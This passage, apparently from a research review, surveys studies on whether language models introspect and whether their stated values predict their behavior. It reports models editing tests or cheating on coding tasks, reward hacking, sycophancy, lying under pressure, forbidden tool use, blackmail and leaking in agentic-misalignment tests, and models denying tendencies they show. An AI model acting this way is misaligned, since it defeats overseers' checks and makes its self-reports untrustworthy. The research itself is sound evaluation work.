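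Researchers asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a sentence and then judge whether their sampling temperature was high or low. Some prompts asked for a factual sentence, some for a crazy one, and some for neither. The subject was elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from World of Warcraft). They ran each combination three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature.

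In a second study, all four models judged their own and one another's sentences, and were told what kind of sentence the prompt had asked for. Song and colleagues used only sentences generated at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5, which should be the easiest to tell apart. The models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models judged it.

Temperature is an odd test of self-knowledge because the software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities. A model could detect it only indirectly, for example from words in its output to which it had assigned low probability. That would give the model some advantage over another model with different probabilities, but these models showed no sign of using that advantage. The result is much weaker evidence about access to states inside the network than about the ability to detect temperature.

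### Predicting whether an answer will be right

Ashuach and colleagues tested for privileged access without asking the model anything. They used classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, based on either its own hidden states or another model's. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a network's layers pass along as they process text. The researchers recorded them from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B at the end of each question.

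Agreement between models can hide the advantage of predicting a model's correctness from its own hidden states. Suppose models A and B answer 1,000 questions, and on 800 of them they are both right or both wrong. A classifier that could tell perfectly from B's hidden states when B is right would also predict A's correctness on those 800 questions, with no information specific to A. A classifier that predicted A's correctness from A's own hidden states with 80% accuracy would get the same overall score. But on the other 200 questions, the classifier using B's hidden states would always be wrong about A, while the one using A's could still be right about 160 times.

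The researchers therefore trained the classifiers on all the questions but also scored them on only the questions where just one of the two models was right. They didn't train on those questions alone because A is right on them exactly when B is wrong, so a classifier could learn to predict from B's hidden states whether B was right and then reverse the answer.

On these questions, a model's own hidden states gave better predictions for every combination of three models and three sets of factual questions, but the advantage was small. The researchers measured it by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a version of the analysis that added a larger model, most of the factual advantages were between 0.015 and 0.034. The figures imply that the three original models' own classifiers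 scored only about 0.50 to 0.57, so these cases were hard to predict even from a model's own hidden states.

The scoring also puts the outside classifier at a disadvantage, because it will make errors on exactly these questions if it has learned to recognize when B is right. This could exaggerate the gap, but B's hidden states could cause these errors only if they contained information specific to B. The gap is therefore still evidence that networks contain some information about their own correctness that other networks lack.

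For factual questions, the advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew in later ones. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the advantage reflects whether a particular model retrieves the fact. Mathematics showed no advantage, perhaps because difficulty there depends more on the problem than on the model. Researchers could test values the same way, by scoring forecasts on dilemmas where two models choose differently.

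### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey tested whether models can report an internal state that an experimenter has induced. To find the pattern of activity for a word such as "dust," Lindsey recorded a model's activity on the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern back into the network during a different conversation, a method called concept injection. In that conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts and that some trials were controls, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

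To succeed, a model had to report an injected thought before it mentioned the concept, and then name the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that had already written "dust" for no reason could infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the models tested in 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Lindsey also tried several variations on Opus 4.1:

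| What the experimenter did | Result |
|---|---|
| Injected nothing | No reported detections in 100 trials |
| Injected a concept, and invited the model to name any concept if it detected none | Detection in 18% of 50 trials |
| Injected a random pattern at much greater strength | Reported detection in 9 of 100 trials |
| Injected a concept, and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" | "Yes" answers rose from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept |

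Inviting the model to name any concept was a way to test whether it was answering "yes" only to get a chance to mention the injected word. The detection rate barely changed, which counts against that explanation.

Most trials failed. In one, the model denied detecting anything after "ocean" was injected, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high injection strengths, the concept could dominate its response, and a model injected with "vegetables" wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me." Lindsey warns that even in successful trials, the model may have made up further details, such as how intense the thought felt.

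Another experiment tested whether a model could tell what it had meant to say. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread," into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant it. The model normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before that word, the model tended to say it had intended the word. It apparently based this answer on its earlier internal state, since the text alone could not account for it. But the model had not chosen the word, so a self-report can depend on a real internal state and still be wrong about why the model did something.

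Some models may detect more than they report. Pearson-Vogel, Vaněk and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that almost always denied that a concept had been injected, although its middle layers contained clear signs of the injection. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection might work, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The model's answers also gave more information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, 1.05 bits instead of 0.61. Naming nine equally common concepts perfectly would give about 3.17 bits, so the model was still often wrong, but the added information did more than make it say "yes" more often.

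### Explanations that don't need introspection

Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment that researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. In one kind, a model predicts labels that the experimenter derived from the model's own hidden states. Ji-An and colleagues (2025), for instance, recorded a Llama model's activity on short statements such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried," and used that activity to sort the statements into two groups. After seeing some labeled examples, the model labeled new statements with accuracy well above chance.

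The model might have inferred what the statements in each group had in common, such as good or bad behavior. To check, Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the input words alone, before any layer had processed them. In one version of the task, these classifiers matched or beat the model. In another, they based the labels on an arbitrary feature of the hidden states, unrelated to the statements' meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

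The same weakness appeared in a test of whether models know how strongly they hold a belief when the prompt contradicts it, for example with the claim that Rome is the capital of France. Classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome," did at least as well as the models.

Arbitrary labels are a demanding test, since a person can report being angry without being able to report on an arbitrary combination of neurons. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models can also report only a limited set of their internal representations, while a much larger share of their processing is automatic. A model could therefore have privileged access to that set and still fail on arbitrary labels. The classifiers' success is a stronger objection to privileged access, because they matched the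 model's score using only the text.

The other re-examination concerned concept injection. A model might answer "yes" because something about the trial is unusual, without detecting a change to its activity. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt told the model "You are obsessed with X", without altering its activity. Like Claude, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had detected some injections with very few false alarms, but they also reported injected thoughts on many of the new trials. When the researchers offered a third answer, for manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

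This is good evidence that the two models were not specifically detecting interference with their activity. It is weaker evidence against the claim that models can report which concept is active, because an instruction to obsess over dust presumably activates the concept of dust too. A model that reported a thought about dust in both cases could have identified the concept correctly while being wrong about its source. Singh and colleagues accept that a system that does monitor itself might not know where its states came from, and they don't conclude that the models lack introspection.

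They also could not run their test on the Claude models, because only Anthropic has access to those models' internal activity. Lindsey found some evidence that those models can separate thoughts from text. When Lindsey injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, the model could often name the concept and still copy the sentence correctly.

A different explanation is that injection makes a model less sure of whatever it was about to answer. A model that would have said "no" then becomes more likely to say "yes," and the injected pattern, still active, supplies the word that follows. *Introspection or entropy?* tests this idea on 14 open models. Lindsey had found that injection did not produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no." But counting answers can miss a shift if "yes" starts out very unlikely. The table shows the effect of adding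 4 to the log-odds of "yes," which are ln(P(yes)/P(no)), in two invented cases:

| Log-odds before | Chance of "yes" before | Log-odds after | Chance of "yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2 | 88% |
| −10 | 0.005% | −6 | 0.25% |

The shift is the same size in both rows, but counting answers would reveal only the first. On average, injection raised the 14 models' log-odds of answering "yes" about as much on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" as on the detection question, though individual models differed widely in both directions. In a further test, the question named one concept, and the experimenter injected either that concept or an unrelated one. No model was significantly more likely to say "yes" when the injected concept matched the named one.

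The results of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues are harder to explain this way, because the model's answers did contain information about which concept was present. The researchers also injected the concepts into the earlier context, so it is less obvious that the pattern directly supplied the word. Differences in prompting may account for some of the conflict.

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated existing injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent success. Shiller also examined how far models deny having mental states because they identify as AI, which could hide an ability to detect injections.

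Shiller's conclusion depends partly on the assumption that current training is unlikely to produce introspection. Someone who expected introspection to emerge as models improved could read the same mixed results as early signs of it. Shiller also notes that outsiders can't directly test the leading companies' models, which are the most plausible candidates for introspection, and argues that researchers with access should now show that these models really are different. Lindsey's 20% result remains the best evidence for those models, but simpler explanations account for the results on open models well enough that it needs retesting with the newer controls.

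### From a present state to a value

Even a model that could detect every concept active in its network might be unable to report its own values accurately. For example, an interviewer might ask it how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure. Any pull toward pleasing an insistent user would arise in conversations with such users, so there would be none to detect during the interview. Unlike a person, the model normally couldn't remember the pull from earlier conversations, because its separate contexts share only the weights. It would need to have learned about the tendency in training or be able to infer it from its weights, and concept injection doesn't test for either.

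A model's ability to detect its present state could still help researchers interpret a single choice. If a model detected a pull toward pleasing the user as it changed an answer, it could report that this pull, not new evidence, caused the change. That report would help researchers distinguish misplaced priorities from poor judgment about the facts. They would need many such reports to learn how often models change answers to please users, and the "bread" experiment suggests that some reports would give the wrong cause.

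Training a model to notice injected concepts doesn't seem to give it much general self-knowledge. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small model to detect injected concepts with 100% accuracy and name them with 84% accuracy. The training helped only to a limited extent on other tasks, such as controlling which concept was active.

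A model that fails these tests might still know its values. It could have learned an accurate description of its tendencies without being able to detect an injected concept, just as a person can be right about being generous without being able to say what is happening in their brain.

Models have shown limited knowledge of other lasting facts about themselves. For a quick experiment in *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the instructions that normally include this information. They identified their family, such as Claude, but not their version. Recent models also underestimated their own capabilities, and barely revised their estimates after using the web and writing code to test themselves. Variengien suggests that models' beliefs about themselves may come more from text about earlier models than from their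 own behavior. If that is also true of values, a model asked about its priorities may be describing the assistants in its training data.

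## Stated values compared directly with choices

Many researchers who study whether models act on their values ask a model what it prefers, put it in a situation where that preference could affect its behavior, and measure how closely its behavior matches what it said. They don't ask the model to predict its own choices. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models this way, using 72 entities a user might donate money to.

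The researchers showed each model every pair of entities and asked which had "the most positive impact on the world." From the 2,556 comparisons, each repeated five times, they ranked the entities by Elo score, a rating that chess organizations calculate from players' wins and losses. Each model also ranked 36 of the entities directly, and its two rankings were similar (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92). The researchers then sent the models requests from simulated users in separate conversations. The table shows the range of correlations across the five models.

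| Behavior | Correlation with stated preference |
|---|---|
| Advising which of two entities should get $1,000 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give such advice (more often for less-preferred entities) | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy on reading questions | −0.24 to 0.64 |
| Success on agentic tasks | No significant difference |

For the reading questions, the user promised to donate a prize to a named entity if the model's answer was right. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the entity, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern. In the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%. In the agentic tasks, where models used tools to solve research and cybersecurity problems, Slama and colleagues used only each model's five most and five least preferred entities, so they could have missed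 a small effect.

In other studies, agreement between models' stated values and their choices also ranges from near-perfect to nonexistent. Much of the difference depends on how closely the question resembles the choice, whether both occur in the same conversation, and whether acting on the stated preference would mean working harder.

### Questions that resemble the choice

Asking a model which entity does the most good is almost the same as asking it where to donate. The $100,000 request even included an instruction that more money go to "more useful" entities. The high correlations are therefore mostly evidence that models answer nearly the same question consistently in separate conversations, though they also show that the models' rankings affect the advice users receive.

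Answers to broad questions about values predict choices much less well, as the compatibility principle from research on people would suggest. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared answers to a questionnaire about human values with choices in written scenarios, and found only modest correspondence in both people and models. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated values with the dialogue they wrote for 4,941 scenarios. The dialogue often didn't match the stated values, even when the models reasoned explicitly about values before writing it.

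A question about the right decision can still fail if it doesn't ask for the choice itself. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models medical cases. For each case, a model estimated the chance that the patient was ill and separately chose whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They also asked each model how heavily it weighed a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral.

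Suppose a model's stated losses are 1 for a false alarm, 1 for a deferral and 10 for a missed illness, and it gives a patient a 20% chance of being ill. Diagnosing the illness has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, ruling it out has 0.2 × 10 = 2, and deferring has 1. By its stated losses, the model should diagnose the illness. If it defers, its choice fits other losses better, such as 1 for a false alarm, 0.3 for a deferral and 3 for a missed illness. With those, the expected losses are 0.8 for diagnosing, 0.6 for ruling out and 0.3 for deferring.

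Yamin and colleagues worked backward in this way to find the weights that best fit each model's choices. The table gives the share of actual decisions that each set of weights matched.

| Model | Weights stated in general | Weights stated for the case | Weights inferred from choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
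| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

Picking one of the three options at random would match about 33% of decisions, so some of the stated weights were no better than guessing. The inferred weights had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. In some settings the models almost always deferred, so a rule of "always defer" would also have done well there.

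The models may also have had no fixed weights to report. When the researchers added a model's own probability estimate to the prompt, the model deferred less and the weights inferred from its choices changed, so no single statement of its weights could have been right for both prompts.

### Allowing a model to answer "it depends"

The answer options a model is given can change how consistent it looks. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs, and ranked the values by how often the models chose each one. They then ranked the values again using the models' choices in 3,000 written dilemmas, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

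A model forced to pick one value will pick one even when it has no real preference, which adds noise to its ranking. When Mahajan and colleagues let models answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions and excluded those answers, the correlations rose, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. But when models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, many correlations fell to around zero or below, because too few decisive choices remained to produce a reliable ranking.

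The better-matching rankings rested on at most about half of the comparisons, because models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the abstract questions. An auditor could reasonably give more weight to a priority that a model states when it can also answer "it depends." But the model then states no priority for many conflicts between values, and it may still have to act on one of them in use.

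The dilemmas are also hypothetical. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, argue that hypothetical choices do not reveal preferences because the model faces no consequences. They had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. All 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The effect size implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time. A model could truthfully say that it never lies to please people and still avoid the conversations that would test this.

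### The effect of a shared conversation

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether a model's stated intentions predict its behavior better when both occur in the same conversation. They gave 11 models questionnaires about four specific behaviors, then measured each behavior:

- **Confidence:** The model answers factual questions, rates its confidence and then rates it again. The researchers call this task "honesty," but it measures how well confidence matches accuracy, not lying.
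- **Sycophancy:** The model answers a moral dilemma, sees someone else's conflicting opinion and answers again.
- **Risk:** The model decides how many cards to turn over in a game where some carry penalties.
- **Implicit bias:** The model pairs words in a test of stereotyped associations.

Each model repeated the tasks under different settings, such as the randomness of its output and the wording of its instructions. The first two columns of figures show how closely its self-reports and behavior varied together across these settings. The last two show how closely its self-reports matched between the two arrangements, and how closely its behavior did.

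| Task | Self-report and behavior, same conversation | Self-report and behavior, separate conversations | Stability of self-report | Stability of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link overall when the conversations were separate. The link for Qwen3 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Questionnaires about broad personality traits predicted almost nothing in either arrangement.

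A model's earlier answer is part of its input, so it can influence the behavior it seems to predict later in the same conversation. Suppose a model normally gives way to a conflicting opinion in 60 of 100 cases. After writing that it intends to rely on its own judgment, it gives way in 20. After a questionnaire about deferring to others, it endorses deferring and gives way in 80. Its statements look accurate both times, but in a new conversation it gives way in 60 cases again.

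The sycophancy results fit this explanation. When the researchers separated the conversations, the models' self-reports stayed fairly stable, but their behavior did not. The stability of behavior was −0.96 for Qwen3 235B and −0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas random variation alone would have put it near zero for every model. This suggests that the questionnaire had systematically changed their behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues observe that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it, even when not told to.

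The link that remained on the confidence task is better evidence of a lasting tendency, but Kocielnik and colleagues call it provisional because the design prevented them from running one of their checks. The negative correlations for implicit bias do not necessarily mean that good intentions made the bias worse. For each task, the questionnaire came in two versions describing opposing policies, and the researchers reversed the behavior score to match the version. A model that always endorsed unbiased answers more than quick, intuitive ones, and always showed the same bias, could therefore get a negative correlation.

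Models' statements match their choices most closely when they state a decision and act on it in the same response. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), two models that marked their decisions with an explicit label contradicted them in only 0.7% and 1.8% of cases. Software that extracted the decisions from ordinary prose had reported rates of 26.4% and 22.0%, mostly because it misread the decisions.

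A shared conversation can also make a model less consistent. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) asked seven models to choose between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later. Telling a model it was under pressure raised its measured impatience 2.8-fold in a new conversation, but 12.6-fold when the same words followed an earlier round of choices. They suggest that models take a repeated question as a request for a different answer.

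Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking of the 16 values into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. This did not reliably improve the match between the ranking and the model's choices, and it made the Claude models less consistent. A ranking of 16 values may give too little guidance about a particular case, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues' questionnaires named the behavior that was tested afterward.

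Kocielnik and colleagues also gave models detailed characters to play, which generally made their self-reports more stable across conversations but did not make their behavior match those reports. Steady answers across many interviews, such as those Anthropic looks for, are therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave.

### Preferences that do not lead to more effort

A model can give advice in line with a preference without extra effort, but it would have to work differently to write a better essay for a preferred cause. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether preferences affect models' work in this way. They first had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. The choices were coherent enough that a ranking fitted to them predicted new choices with 94% accuracy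 on average.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told each model in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. For each task, they compared an entry written for an outcome the model ranked high with one written for an outcome it ranked low. Three other models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

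The entry for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. Larger differences in preference did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

The models could have done better work, since entries written with a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time. The sponsor also had some effect, because entries written for harmful causes won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached. It is therefore hard to attribute the result to the models having no room to improve or being unaffected by the promised outcome.

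Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences do not act as incentives. The stated rankings could still be accurate, because a model might prefer one outcome but put equal effort into each if it also holds that every user deserves equally good work. Slama and colleagues similarly suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh their preferences about who benefits. Researchers would need to ask about conflicts between a preference and another value to tell whether the preference is weak or overridden.

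### Rejecting shortcuts and then cheating

Ozer and Nti also compared what models say about shortcuts with what they do. They gave each model 200 written dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing software test as skipped. In half of the dilemmas, they asked the model to imagine having human impulses such as stress.

In a separate study, Ozer and Nti had models work as coding agents on 20 small programming tasks. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would count as accepted when all tests passed. They counted an attempt as cheating if the model edited the tests or wrote code that satisfied the contradictory test.

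| Model | Chose the shortcut in dilemmas | Cheated on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 86% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, combined | 16% | 67% |

Across five models at three levels of pressure, the correlation between stated and actual shortcuts was 0.30, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). It fell to 0.08 when the researchers added Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Ozer and Nti warn against drawing strong conclusions from these figures because they tested few models and the dilemmas were a different kind of task from the coding. The most informative result is that four models rejected every shortcut in the dilemmas, but two of them went on to cheat in most of their coding attempts.

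The dilemmas labeled one option as honest, while the coding instructions left the model to decide whether the specification or the tests came first. In another 280 attempts, the researchers added a sentence saying that the specification took priority, and no model cheated. So when GPT-5.6 Sol rejected shortcuts, it may have meant something narrower than a reader would assume. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of the cheating, because in 31% of the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, its reasoning described its own approach as a hack or as cheating.

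When nearly every model gives the same answer about its values, that answer can't be used to predict which ones will misbehave. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models expressed strong commitment to their rules in every run, then broke them under pressure in 2.9%, 5.5% and 6.2% of runs. Their stated commitment was fairly accurate as a rough description of their usual behavior, but it was useless for predicting which model or run would be an exception.

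### Whether another model's statements would predict as well

None of these comparisons tests whether another model's statements would have predicted the same choices. Slama and colleagues' correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 describe how each model treats different entities. If all five models share the same views about which entities do good, any model's ranking could predict the others' choices, and the correlations would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

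Models share many preferences. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the typical correlation between two models' preferences was about 0.79 for types of question and 0.5 to 0.6 for types of paid work. Slama and colleagues don't report how closely their models' rankings agreed, but the effect of different levels of agreement is easy to estimate. Suppose model A's ranking correlates 0.95 with its own advice, and model B's ranking is related to that advice only through its similarity to A's ranking. The expected correlation between B's ranking and A's advice is then 0.95 times the correlation between the two models' rankings.

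| Correlation between A's and B's rankings | B's ranking with A's advice | A's ranking with A's advice | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A correlation of 0.95 between a model's ranking and its own advice could therefore occur whether the ranking matches that advice much better than it matches other models' advice or hardly better at all. Researchers with rankings and advice from five models could check by correlating every ranking with every set of advice, then seeing whether the five same-model correlations are higher than the other 20. Even if they are, the reason might only be that a model gives similar answers to similar questions.

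Comparing models with one another avoids part of this problem, because a belief that all models share can't explain differences between them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compared models this way and found an average correlation of only 0.09 between their self-descriptions and human ratings. The low correlation can't be explained by the use of questions designed for human personalities, because the paper's 300 questions were about habits typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers.

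Models did somewhat better at describing how wordy they are. Their self-reports correlated 0.40 with human ratings, though with only 25 models the true correlation could be zero. The self-reports correlated just 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote. Each model's answers were very stable over 30 repetitions, so random variation doesn't explain the weak results.

That comparison tests whether models can describe how they differ. Unlike Blandfort and Pawar's tests, it doesn't have models predict a particular behavior or have other models try to predict it.

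## Predicting rates of behavior across situations

Blandfort and Pawar ran the most direct test so far of whether a model's description of its own behavior is specific to that model. They measured how often models gave in to users, lied under pressure or used forbidden tools in many kinds of situation, and asked the models to predict those rates. They then compared these predictions with others that used the same information but did not rely on the model's knowledge of itself.

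The study used nine evaluations and 15 forecasting methods. It had 12 model entries. Six were small and mid-sized models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 nano. The other six were three larger models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each counted twice because it was run with and without written reasoning. None of the models had been trained to predict itself. The tests ran from June to August 2026, so they don't cover newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

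### Conditions and measured rates

A condition is a kind of situation for which the researchers measure one rate. In the sycophancy evaluation, each exam subject is a condition, and the rate is the share of the model's correct answers in that subject that it abandons when a user pushes back.

| Evaluation | What the researchers measured | One condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct exam answer under pushback | An exam subject |
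| Capability | Answering exam questions correctly | An exam subject |
| Reward hacking | Picking an answer the model believes is wrong because it carries the most points | An exam subject |
| DiscrimEval | Deciding differently about loans, jobs or parole depending on the applicant's demographics | A type of decision and a demographic group |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool instead of a safe one as pressure rises | A task scenario |
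| Airline rules | Changing a booking in a way the airline's policy forbids | A task or type of rule |
| Airline handoffs | Passing the same customers to a human agent | A task or type of rule |
| MASK | Asserting something the model doesn't believe when its instructions press it to | A topic and a style of prompt |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmailing someone, leaking secrets or letting someone die when the model's goal is under threat | A scenario with a particular goal and threat |

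The exam covers both a model's capability and its misconduct, which is a useful contrast because capability is not a moral matter. A model that answers questions about its accuracy well but questions about its misconduct badly might be withholding information.

### Scoring a forecast

Blandfort and Pawar score a set of forecasts mainly by its correlation with the measured rates across conditions. This tests whether the model predicts more misbehavior in the conditions where it misbehaves more. In the invented example below, one forecaster is far too optimistic and the other gets the average exactly right.

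| Subject | Measured rate | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 10% | 2% | 30% |
| Biology | 30% | 6% | 30% |
| Law | 50% | 10% | 30% |

Forecaster A has a correlation of 1, even though its figures are too low by 24 percentage points on average. Forecaster B scores zero because its figures don't show which subjects are riskier. The researchers therefore report separately how far forecasts are too high or too low.

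Even a perfect forecaster would not reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates contain random error. Suppose a model's true rates vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 15 points. If it gives way about 40% of the time and the researchers test it on 20 questions per subject, chance alone gives each measured rate an error of about 11 points. True differences between subjects therefore account for 15²/(15² + 11²), or 0.65, of the variance in the measured rates. The highest correlation a perfect forecaster could expect, called the noise ceiling, is the square root of that, about 0.81. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the ceiling by simulation for every combination of model and evaluation, and dropped combinations with a ceiling below 0.71, where random error accounts for more than half the variance.

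The model-specific share is 1 − (r/c)², where c is the ceiling and r is the correlation between the model's rates and the cross-model mean. In the example above, if r were 0.57, r/c would be about 0.70 and the share about 0.5. The share depends on which other models are in the comparison, so the researchers use it to rank the evaluations and don't treat it as an exact measure.

The researchers chose the wording of each question using some of the conditions, then fixed it and scored the forecasts once on the rest. They had also written down 13 expected outcomes beforehand, of which nine held as specified, one held in part and three failed.

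### Asking about "you" and about AI agents in general

The table gives the average correlation for the main kinds of forecast, over all the evaluations and models that could be scored.

| What the forecast draws on | Whose behavior the question is about | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model itself | 0.04 |
| The same situation as a conflict between two values | The model itself | 0.09 |
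| A description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Two descriptions, choosing where the behavior is more likely | The model itself | 0.22 |
| The exact test items | The model itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each answering about itself | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates (the cross-model mean) | No question asked | 0.53 |

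Plain self-reports gave almost no information about the situations in which a model was more likely to misbehave. On PropensityBench, every model gave the same flat denial for every scenario.

The question about two values comes closest to a stated value, and it included a warning that real behavior is rarely all-or-nothing. The answers predicted behavior barely better than plain self-reports, although research on people's attitudes suggests that tying the priority to a specific situation should have helped. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that, within individual models, agreement with statements of preference had no consistent relationship with behavior in matching scenarios, and for several traits the relationship was negative.

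Showing models the exact items helped much more. For instance, they saw the exam question and the user's objection, then estimated their own chance of giving way. The correlation with behavior was still only 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you" predicted behavior at least as well. The correlation was about 0.03 higher with the generic-agent question, but this difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval includes an advantage of at most about 0.03 for the question about "you."

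Other models' answers about themselves were even better predictors, with an estimated lead of 0.11 over the model's own answers on the eight evaluations for which the researchers had set expectations. This comparison favors the other models somewhat because it averages the answers of several of them, which cancels out individual mistakes. A single other model might not have had the same lead. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea of privileged access.

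The cross-model mean had a larger advantage because it used actual measurements. Blandfort and Pawar don't treat it as a score that self-prediction has to beat. It also can't be used for situations that nobody has tested on any model, which are the situations where an auditor would most want a self-report.

### Where there was most to know

An average over nine evaluations could hide self-knowledge on the few where models really differ. The table shows six evaluations ordered by model-specific share, with correlations for forecasts from the exact items.

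| Evaluation | Model-specific share | About "you" | About agents in general | Other models' answers | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline rules | 0.97 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 | 7 |
| DiscrimEval | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 33 |
| Airline handoffs | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 7 |
| PropensityBench | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 10 |
| Reward hacking | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 23 |
| Capability | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 23 |

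On both airline tests, answers to questions about "you" correlated with models' actual behavior more strongly than answers about agents in general, by 0.20. This gap is weak evidence of self-knowledge. With only seven conditions, the correlation for a single model can easily be off by 0.4, and averaging over a dozen entries removes only part of that error. Other models' answers about themselves also predicted a model's behavior about as well on handoffs and better on rules, which they shouldn't have if the gap came from a model's knowledge of itself.

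Results on PropensityBench point the other way. Models differ a good deal on it, and they gave useful answers to questions about agents in general, but they mostly gave denials when the question was about "you". They evidently had some idea of which scenarios would tempt an AI agent but didn't apply it to themselves.

### Whose behavior an answer fits best

An accurate forecast isn't necessarily based on knowledge of the model that made it, so Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's forecasts against every model's measured behavior. If Llama's forecasts come from knowledge of Llama, they should match Llama's behavior better than they match GPT-5.5's.

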